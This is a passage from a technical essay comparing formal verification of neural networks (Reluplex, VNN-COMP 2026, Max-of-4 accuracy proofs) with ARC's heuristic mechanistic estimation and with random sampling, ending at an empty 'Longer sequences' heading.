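Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, treated proving a property as a search for a counterexample. Their solver takes constraints that describe the input region, the network's arithmetic and a violation of the property. If no assignment of numbers meets all the constraints, the property holds. Only the relus are nonlinear, so the solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. It lets a relu's input and output disagree temporarily and repairs the disagreements as it goes. If the repairs don't work, it splits the relu into its on and off cases. *Conv-Reluplex*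 (2026) says this splitting is often unnecessary. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which were ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could analyse.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 relus, so a program that tried every combination of on and off would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the latest edition of an annual competition for verifiers, each of the 186 ACAS Xu questions had a time limit of 116 seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

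The usefulness of a proof over a region depends on which inputs the region contains. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, concerns small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Software first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked verifiers to prove that every point in the box gets the right class. The proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them correspond to no sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

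Some properties apply much more widely. Those in another benchmark, cersyve, concern safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, and they cover the whole bounded state space. This is possible because one simple rule describes what the network should do everywhere.

### Why exact answers can take so long

Deciding exactly whether some input in a region violates a property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every case.

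3-SAT is an NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a logical formula, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". A formula like this can be turned into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and one unit for each clause. The unit for the clause above is relu(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so for such inputs it equals 1 exactly when every clause holds.

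The construction must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. Feeding 2x − 1 into the tiny network gives 1 − relu(2x − 1) − relu(1 − 2x), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of this quantity over all the variables. The solutions of the formula are therefore exactly the inputs that make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

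The problem is also in NP. Once we know which ReLUs are on at a violating input, the network becomes linear, so a computer can quickly check whether such an input exists.

A network built this way for v variables and c clauses has c + 2v ReLUs. One competition benchmark uses networks of that size with up to 100 variables. Its designer chose formulas whose answers he already knew, so the benchmark can expose bugs in the verifiers.

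Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, and it appears to be even harder. Most complexity theorists believe that true statements of this kind don't always have short proofs. If they are right, then for some networks every proof of a true robustness claim is extremely long, whatever method produces it. These results concern the worst case, however, and a trained network may have structure that a network built to be hard to verify lacks.

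### What solvers manage

In the main track of the 2026 competition, tools had to answer 3,373 questions about 467 networks, each within a time limit. For each question a tool could prove the property, produce a counterexample or give up. The table shows four of the thirteen tools.

| Tool | Questions settled | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
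| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (second) | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT (fourth) | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner settled about 94% of the questions. It combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch-and-bound, which Ladner and colleagues say is again the approach of the best tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but both disadvantages affect its counterexample count too. Finding counterexamples therefore seems to be much easier than proving that none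 exist.

The questions vary greatly in difficulty. While preparing one benchmark, its designer ran the winning tool on six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make robustness provable, using 10,000 test images for each. With 1,000 seconds per image, the tool could not settle 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, including 14% of those for the worst network. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the two vision transformers in its ViT benchmark have at most 76,000 each.

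The right answer to most of the questions is unknown, so the organisers count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Some of these claims do not rest on a proof. SobolBox, which came twelfth, reports a property as holding when its samples and optimiser find no violation, and its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound. Two other tools use a statistical method for some networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. One benchmark hides counterexamples where gradient search is unlikely to find them, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a property as holding.

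### A theorem and a program

A proof that a network labels one image of a truck correctly under small changes does not show how accurate the network is on other images. Proving average accuracy requires an argument that covers the whole input set, where the right answer varies. Max-of-4, the task of finding the largest of four integers from 0 to 63, is simple enough for such an argument.

Each proof by Gross and colleagues pairs a general theorem with a computation. The computation is a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The theorem states that, for every network M′ of the given design,

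C(M′) ≤ average accuracy of M′.

Running C on a trained network M then gives a proven lower bound, b = C(M). The theorem takes only a few pages, so nearly all of the proof's length is the record of the computation. The researchers therefore estimate length by counting FLOPs.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem, but its bound is vacuous. Exhaustive enumeration also satisfies it, and its bound is exact. The interesting programs lie between these two extremes. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 programs, including enumeration, and ran them on all 151 trained copies of the network. Once someone has proved the theorem for a program, bounding the accuracy of a new copy only requires running the program again.

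### The cubic proof, step by step

The most successful of the shorter proofs is the cubic proof, whose cost grows with the cube of the number of possible integers. It starts by separating the paths through which an input affects the scores. One path leads directly from the last integer to the scores. The others pass through the attention head, which mixes information from all four positions. Fix the largest integer m and the last integer q, and let L(w) be the score of a wrong answer w minus the score of m. Then

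L(w) = D(q, w) + Σᵢ αᵢ [ T(tᵢ, w) + P(i, w) ],

where tᵢ is the integer in position i, αᵢ is that position's share of the attention, D is the contribution of the direct path, T is what the head adds because of the integer it reads, and P is what it adds because of the position. The shares are

αᵢ = eᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼ, with eᵢ = exp( A(q, tᵢ) + B(q, i) ),

where A scores the integer and B the position. The network is right when L(w) is negative for every w other than m.

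Multiplying the weight matrices together once produces tables for all five quantities, three of them 64 by 64 and two 64 by 4. The tables contain 12,800 numbers in total, which are all the program needs from the network.

The position term P is close to zero in the trained copies, so the program pessimises it by replacing its weighted average with its largest value, which the average can never exceed. Doing the same with T would give a bound of 0%, because the worst case would put all the attention on the most misleading integer and none on the maximum.

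So the program first sorts the inputs into groups, then treats T more carefully. Each group contains all sequences with the same largest integer m, the same last integer q, and the same number c of integers smaller than m in the first three positions. For example, the sequence 5, 20, 40, 33 belongs to the group with m = 40, q = 33 and c = 2. That group has 4,800 sequences, because the two smaller integers can each take 40 values and the 40 can be in any of the three positions.

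Within a group, the program checks only "pure" sequences, in which all the smaller integers in the first three positions are equal. To see why this is enough, compare the mixed sequence 5, 20, 40, 33 with the pure sequences 5, 5, 40, 33 and 20, 20, 40, 33. For a given wrong answer w, the T part of L(w) is the fraction Σ eᵢ T(tᵢ, w) / Σ eᵢ. The factor exp(B) for each of the first two positions is the same in all three sequences, so the mixed sequence's numerator is an average of the two pure numerators, weighted by those factors, and its denominator is an average of the two pure denominators with the same weights. The mixed fraction therefore lies between the two pure fractions, so the mixed sequence can't favour a wrong answer more than the worse pure sequence does. If the network is right on both pure sequences, it is right on the mixed one.

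Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. The same reasoning covers three smaller integers, and any number of them in longer sequences.

Order still matters slightly, because the head attends more to some positions than others. The researchers prove that the worst order puts the copies of the smaller integer in either the positions that attract the most attention or those that attract the least. The program therefore checks only these two arrangements and keeps the worse result. This saves little in Max-of-4, where there are never more than three orders to check, but the number of orders rises quickly with longer sequences.

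This leaves one check for each combination of m, q, c and smaller integer t′, or 178,816 checks instead of one for each of the 16,777,216 sequences. For speed, the program also uses the worst wrong answer w for each term of the sum separately, even though a real mistake involves a single w. This loosens the bound a little more.

The last step is to count the sequences proven correct. Suppose that in the group with m = 40, q = 33 and c = 2, the checks succeed for 38 of the 40 possible values of t′. Every sequence whose two smaller integers both come from those 38 values is then correct, which makes 3 × 38² = 4,332 of the group's 4,800 sequences. The program adds up these counts over all groups and divides by 64⁴ to get the bound. The bound can be lower than the true accuracy because the two failed checks remove 468 sequences from the count, although the network may well get most of them right.

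### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The table gives the main results for Max-of-4, with the mean and standard deviation of each bound over the 151 copies. Here v is the number of possible integers, k the sequence length and d the network's width.

| Proof | Lower bound on accuracy | Estimated FLOPs | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 (exact) | 2⁴⁷ | vᵏ⁺¹kd |
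| Cubic | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | 2²⁵ | v³k² |
| Best sub-cubic | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ | v²k² + v²d |
| The same without the "mean+diff" step | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ | v²k² + v²d |
| Sub-cubic with a standard low-rank bound on the direct path | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | v²k² + vd + v²d |

By these estimates, the cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than enumeration, but its accuracy guarantee is 4.6 percentage points lower. Part of the computational saving reflects how the researchers counted operations. The growth formulas without constant factors suggest a saving of about 33,000 times. Either way, the result shows that formal reasoning about a network's behaviour can take less computation than brute force, which the researchers chose such a simple task to test.

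A sub-cubic program can't examine every combination of m, q and t′. The sub-cubic programs instead handle all sufficiently small values of t′ together, and if the worst of them fails, they count the network as wrong on the whole batch. They also take the worst case of the direct path over the last integer separately from everything else. Each shortcut is sound but combines worst cases that no single input produces, as the interval method did with x = 1 and x = −1.

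The "mean+diff" step recovers some of this loss. Suppose the program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can look at only two variables at a time. Let f be 5 when y = 0 and −5 when y = 1, and let g be −5 when y = 0 and 5 when y = 1. The sum is always 0, but minimising the terms separately gives −10, because each term reaches its minimum at a different y. If the program first adds the average of g over z to the first term and subtracts it from the second, both terms become 0 and the answer is exact. This rearrangement raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same estimated amount of computation.

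It works because someone had studied the network and knew which quantities barely vary. The table A, for instance, depends almost entirely on the size of the integer the head is reading and hardly at all on the last integer in the sequence. Its largest singular value, which measures its strongest single pattern, is about 620 times the next. A program can therefore replace the table with one column of numbers plus a bound on the remainder. The choice of bound matters a great deal. With a standard bound on the remainder of the direct path, the proof in the last row of the results table covers only about 57 of 16.8 million sequences. A bound better suited to how the scores work brings its coverage back to 63.3%.

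Gross and colleagues also value proofs as tests of explanations. Researchers often check an explanation of a network by replacing the parts it leaves out with average or random values to see whether the network still works. A proof must allow for the worst values those parts could take. Among programs of the same type, the bound was tighter for copies whose attention table was closer to a single pattern, as one would expect if the explanation fitted those copies better. The correlation was moderate, and the researchers acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the network. They also found that worst-case allowances for small, unexplained errors build up quickly when a proof multiplies approximations together.

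### The certified set

The theorem for the cubic proof is only about average accuracy, but its proof establishes the stronger result that the network is correct on specific sequences. The program computes the average by counting these sequences, which enumeration verifies one at a time and the cubic proof verifies in groups. Each group in the cubic proof contains every sequence with a given m, q and c whose smaller integers all passed the check. If the program recorded those integers as well as counting them, it would have a complete description of its certified set, the inputs on which the network is provably right.

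For an average copy of Max-of-4, the proof certifies about 16 million sequences and leaves out about 787,000. Enumeration shows that the network makes about 13,400 errors, all of which must be among the uncertified sequences. So about one in 59 of those sequences is a real error. The network gets the rest right, but the proof is too pessimistic to certify them. Running the network on only the uncertified sequences would find every error with about a twentieth of the runs that full enumeration needs.

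A random sample of 10,000 sequences supports an average accuracy above 95.3%, but no random sample identifies an untested sequence on which the network is certain to be right. With a certified set, a user can check whether an input belongs to it before relying on the network's answer.

The certified set also makes the proof usable for other input distributions. Gross and colleagues point out that changing the distribution affects only the final weighting of the groups. Under any distribution over the same 16,777,216 sequences, accuracy is at least the probability of the certified set. The network is always right if an adversary may choose only inputs in that set, but the proven bound falls to 0% if the adversary can choose any sequence. They warn that the bound may be poor for distributions far from the uniform one, because the program may then spend too little computation on the inputs that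 matter most.

### What the proofs leave out

Gross and colleagues did not close the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic, but they described how to do it. It would take a bound ε on the difference between the computed value of C and its value in exact arithmetic, and a bound ε′ on the difference between the accuracy of the ideal network and that of the network as it runs. The proven bound would then be b − ε − ε′. They expect that existing methods could provide both ε and ε′.

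The second difference's effect on accuracy depends on how many sequences end in a near-tie between two scores. The program could avoid most of this problem by certifying a sequence only when every L(w) is below zero by more than the largest possible rounding error.

Competition verifiers face the same difficulty. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. For 2026, the organisers fixed a single reference version of that software and stopped accepting inputs that lie slightly outside the stated region. The results are now reproducible but still depend on the software.

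The published Max-of-4 proofs are also not complete formal objects. The paper includes the general theorems and the programs, but no record of a program's steps on any particular network. A reader who wants to confirm the 95.3% has to download the code, run it and trust the machine, as with any other computation. A full record would let a small, independent checker confirm every step. The verification competition doesn't require such records either, though its organisers list independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

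## The case for estimating from structure without a proof

Pessimising leaves the cubic proof's bound for Max-of-4 about 4.6 percentage points below the network's true accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems from acting against human intentions, supported the work on these proofs but expects such losses to become unmanageable in large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that a proof must bound the effect of every possible interaction between a network's parts, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works.

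Ruling out such interactions is hard even in mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0, although anyone who treats the digits as random would expect it. ARC would accept this as a best guess until someone points out a pattern in the digits.

ARC also considers sampling inadequate, because a sample can show that a network behaves well without showing why. A model might behave well on every input in training and testing but badly on one that nobody tried. ARC therefore wants mechanistic estimates of a network's average behaviour, which are deduced from its weights and don't come with a proven error bound.

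### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes its first example from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, but nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we know nothing about how the two events are related, the natural guess is to multiply their probabilities. This default, called the presumption of independence, gives 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N.

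The guess can be revised. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, yet the same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. That probability accounts for chance but not for a connection between the numbers that the reasoning left out.

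The presumption also applies to computations. Christiano and colleagues work through a small logic circuit with three input bits. Its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of the two signals reaching it is 1, and each signal is 1 for three of the eight possible inputs. If the signals were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64. The true probability is 2/8, because the signals share a source and are both 1 for two of the eight inputs. Including this overlap corrects the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8.

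Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The program should obey some basic rules. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its answer. They knew of no program that satisfied all six of their rules, and the one they proposed for circuits sometimes estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

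### Surprise accounting

ARC scores an explanation by its total surprise in bits, where an event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself, roughly the number of yes-or-no facts that happened to be true, plus the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation. These two parts correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound.

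ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The circuit has two halves that take the same inputs and feed into one final gate.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern across the halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
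| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the total surprise by just over 15, so it gains almost nothing on its own. Together with the matching of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that one half computes the exact negation of the other, so the output is always TRUE.

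The last explanation is also a proof, but surprise accounting doesn't require a proof. If a network has memorised a list of facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise, ARC accepts the list as the explanation.

### A catastrophe with three conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the presumption of independence to rare failures. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we understand the model and the detector well enough to know that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while estimating the probability of catastrophe by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

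Both sample sizes are bare minimums. A million samples contain one example of a one-in-a-million condition on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. Estimating each condition's probability to within about 10% takes 100 million samples per condition. Direct sampling would need 10²⁰ samples for the same precision, so the ratio between the two sample sizes stays the same.

The smaller sample is enough only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion has a feature that causes all three at once. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. There is only a 0.3% chance that 3 million samples include such an input, so evidence of independence would have to come from the structure of the model and the detector.

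### The matching sampling principle

In the same post, ARC set itself a benchmark. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator that reasons from structure can always do at least as well in about the same time. More precisely, for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ. For every tolerance ε > 0, the following then hold:

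- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), the time that 1/ε² runs of the network take, up to a constant factor.
- E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ].
- G is mechanistic.

Here x is the random input we average over, and the context c is another part of the input that also varies at random. Without c, the explanation could contain the answer, such as "99.92%", and the estimator could print it. Adding c makes the estimator answer a question chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. If c were the last integer of a Max-of-4 sequence, an explanation as long as the network's 8,320 weights could still list all 64 answers, but it could not list the 262,144 answers needed if c were the first three integers.

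The error condition averages over c because no estimator could be accurate for every c. A context c might encode an arbitrary computer program, and the explanation, written without knowledge of c, could not describe that program's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from structure, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and contains nothing else useful. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ. ARC defends this seemingly perverse answer by arguing that if the network really does always output 1, a short explanation of that fact exists, and the estimator can return 1 once it has that explanation.

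ARC supports the conjecture with an example. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on about 49% of its inputs, while a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. It is too large to be chance over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so something in the circuit must cause it. Gates may reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations.

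If there is time for only 512 runs, the mechanistic estimate in the second case is only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires only that an estimate match sampling. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling for every possible setting of the weights to do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure, but nobody has proved this.

The principle is only that an explanation exists, which is not useful if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which a procedure builds the explanation π during training and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the total time would double.

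### Cumulant propagation by hand

Cumulant propagation is the method ARC has developed furthest. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

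A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂
h₁ = relu(u₁) and h₂ = relu(u₂)
y = relu(h₁ − h₂)

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, but the steps would be the same for random weights. We want the average of y.

1. Multiplying by weights changes means and covariances in a simple, exact way. Both u₁ and u₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
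2. The relu of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. For the covariance of h₁ and h₂, the method multiplies 0.6 by the average slope of each relu, which is 0.5, and gets 0.15. The true value is 0.180, because this is only the first term of an infinite series.
3. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and estimated variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382.
4. If this difference were Gaussian, the mean of its relu would be 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246.

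The true average of y is 0.178. Tracking only the means and a typical variance, and treating h₁ and h₂ as uncorrelated, gives 0.329, so including the covariance removes more than half of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from treating h₁ − h₂ as Gaussian, although it is exactly 0 for 35% of inputs. Higher-order cumulants describe such departures from a Gaussian, but tracking them can make the estimate worse in very narrow networks.

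The approximation improves with width. In a random network with hundreds of units per layer, each unit sums hundreds of weakly related terms, so the total is close to Gaussian. The covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the width, so the terms omitted in step 2 are small. The variance of a single unit doesn't shrink with width, so step 2 calculates variances without a truncated series. When researchers removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

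### Results for wide random networks

These measurements come from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network that alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a simple function such as relu. The weights and inputs are both random Gaussian, and the task is to estimate the average of each output over the inputs for one particular set of weights.

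Reaching a mean squared error of order ε² by sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because each run multiplies by matrices with n² entries. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time of order only n/ε². The theorem covers networks of fixed depth whose relus are replaced by polynomials, and it requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². It bounds the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular network.

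The experiments used relu networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The researchers found the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ (17 billion) random inputs. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, they beat it by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, the version that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its points more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

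Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average became a small probability. With the FLOPs needed for about 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a relative error under 30%. That many samples would be too few to measure such probabilities. The method outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

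The main theoretical weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K the highest order tracked, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The algorithms also save FLOPs but not yet time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that they often take longer than sampling on actual hardware, because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast.

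Averaging the outputs in these experiments is also easier than estimating accuracy. The method adapts easily to a score that depends only on the network's output, but whether an answer is correct usually depends on the input too, which takes more work to handle.

### Trained networks

Networks with random weights do nothing useful, but every network starts out random before training, so ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC hopes to use an explanation to identify which ones to track.

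ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights. In 2025 it could store the necessary information in the explanation, but it had only partly worked out how to turn that information into an estimate efficiently. The problems in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) have no learned weights, and ARC's public contest for improving its algorithms also uses random networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 weights each.

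The running example, the trained Max-of-K network, is an exception. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, drafted an estimator for it that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the leftover terms instead of assuming the worst. ARC reports that its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. This supports the claim that most of the gap between the proven bounds and the true accuracy comes from worst-case assumptions. But Wu built the estimator by hand for a network that people already understood, so his result doesn't show that an algorithm could find such an explanation.

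In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher writing for himself says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and passed to an estimator. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Trusting an estimate without a bound

The average error in the 2026 theorem limits how often the method can go badly wrong. If the mean squared error over random networks is ε², at most one network in a hundred can have an error above 10ε. But this average is over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for weights that training or an adversary has selected. A confidence bound from sampling covers every network, including one designed to mislead, because its randomness comes from the tester's own draws.

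An explanation π could in principle cover selected weights, but the estimator would have to trust it. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check that π is true, and ARC gives two reasons for accepting this. First, the version with an explaining procedure already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training. Second, some true facts have no short proof. Suppose a training procedure tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A program with a record of the search can report this, but there may be no short proof of it for someone who has only the weights. If the estimator had to check every explanation, ARC would allow it more time by a factor of the length of θ, but ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice. Users would therefore have to trust the explaining procedure, whereas anyone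 can rerun the program behind a Max-of-4 proof.

True explanations can mislead too. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum of three unknown quantities, each either +1 or −1. The default estimate of the sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which true facts to reveal can usually exploit this.

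Access to a network's weights may not protect against deliberate concealment. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing, in any reasonable amount of time, beyond what running it reveals. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing the finished network would not help. ARC proposes watching training and recording structure as it forms. That could work for a developer, but not for someone who receives a finished network without a record of its training.

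Matching sampling is a weak benchmark for rare failures, because when a failure is too rare to be likely to appear in the sample, an estimator that always answers 0 has a smaller squared error than sampling. ARC treats matching sampling as a minimum and expects much better results on networks with a lot of structure. Its rare-event test supports this for random networks, because it measured error relative to the true probability, so an answer of 0 would have counted as a 100% error. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, reports more mixed evidence for trained language models, where the methods that did best were not the ones that analysed the network's internals.

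In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

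## Which method says more about average accuracy for the same computation

Proving that a Max-of-4 network is right on at least 95.3% of sequences takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) FLOPs. A tester could instead use those FLOPs to run the network on random sequences and compute a confidence bound from the results. To compare the two bounds, we need to know how many FLOPs one run of the network (a pass) takes.

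The comparison for Max-of-K is calculated from the network's published dimensions. It is not a result from Gross and colleagues, and it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

### The cost of one pass

Turning the four input integers into lists of 32 numbers takes about 16,000 FLOPs if done as a full matrix multiplication. The attention head's four matrices take about 33,000 more, and calculating the attention shares and mixing the positions takes about 2,000. Producing 64 scores at each of the four positions takes another 16,000. The total for one pass is about 68,000, close to 2¹⁶. A program that looks up the lists instead and scores only the last position needs about 25,000.

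Gross and colleagues have published two different totals for enumeration. In June 2024 they estimated that running all 2²⁴ sequences takes 2⁴⁰ FLOPs, or 2¹⁶ per pass. The final version of their paper gives 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or 2²³ (about 8 million) per pass. The reason for the change is unclear. The lower figure agrees with the direct count. It also implies that enumeration takes about 33,000 times as many FLOPs as the cubic proof, which is consistent with the growth formulas.

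The comparison therefore uses 2¹⁶ FLOPs per pass. The choice matters because at 2²³, the cubic proof's computation would be enough for only four passes, and four correct answers would show only that accuracy is at least 47%.

### 512 random sequences against the cubic proof

Each pass takes 2¹⁶ FLOPs, so 2²⁵ FLOPs are enough for 512 passes. If the network gets all 512 random sequences right, its accuracy is at least 99.4% at 95% confidence. The proof's bound of 95.3% is lower, but it holds with certainty.

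A copy with the mean accuracy of 99.92% gets all 512 samples right about two times in three. One error lowers the bound to 99.1%, and about 16 errors would lower it to 95.3%. In June 2024 the researchers reported a higher cubic bound, about 98%, but a sample of 512 with no errors also gives a higher bound than that.

Proving that accuracy is at least 95.3% adds little certainty if the network gets 512 random sequences all right, because a network with exactly 95.3% accuracy would do that only about twice in 100 billion attempts.

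A sample of 63 sequences is enough to match the proof at 95% confidence if the model makes no errors on them. The proof would therefore give the stronger guarantee for the same computation only if a pass took more than about 530,000 FLOPs, which is eight times the direct count.

The tester can also use far fewer FLOPs per pass by first multiplying the weight matrices into tables, as the cubic proof does. Building the tables takes about 1.3 million FLOPs, and each pass then takes only about 1,000, so the budget allows about 30,000 passes. A typical copy would get about 25 of them wrong, which gives a lower bound of about 99.9% on average accuracy.

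Proofs that take less computation also do no better than sampling. The best sub-cubic proof takes 2²¹ FLOPs, the same as 32 forward passes, and gives a lower bound of 70.2% on average accuracy. A sample of 32 inputs with no errors gives a lower bound of 91%.

FLOP counts also leave out the work of finding a proof. The sub-cubic programs need a table of gaps, which record how far below the maximum the other integers must be before the network is reliably right. Gross and colleagues note that the obvious way of finding these gaps takes longer than enumeration, although they expect it would be easy to speed up. The length of the proof includes only storing and checking the table. It excludes the time people spent studying the network, which they need to do only once and which random sampling doesn't require.

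### Longer sequences

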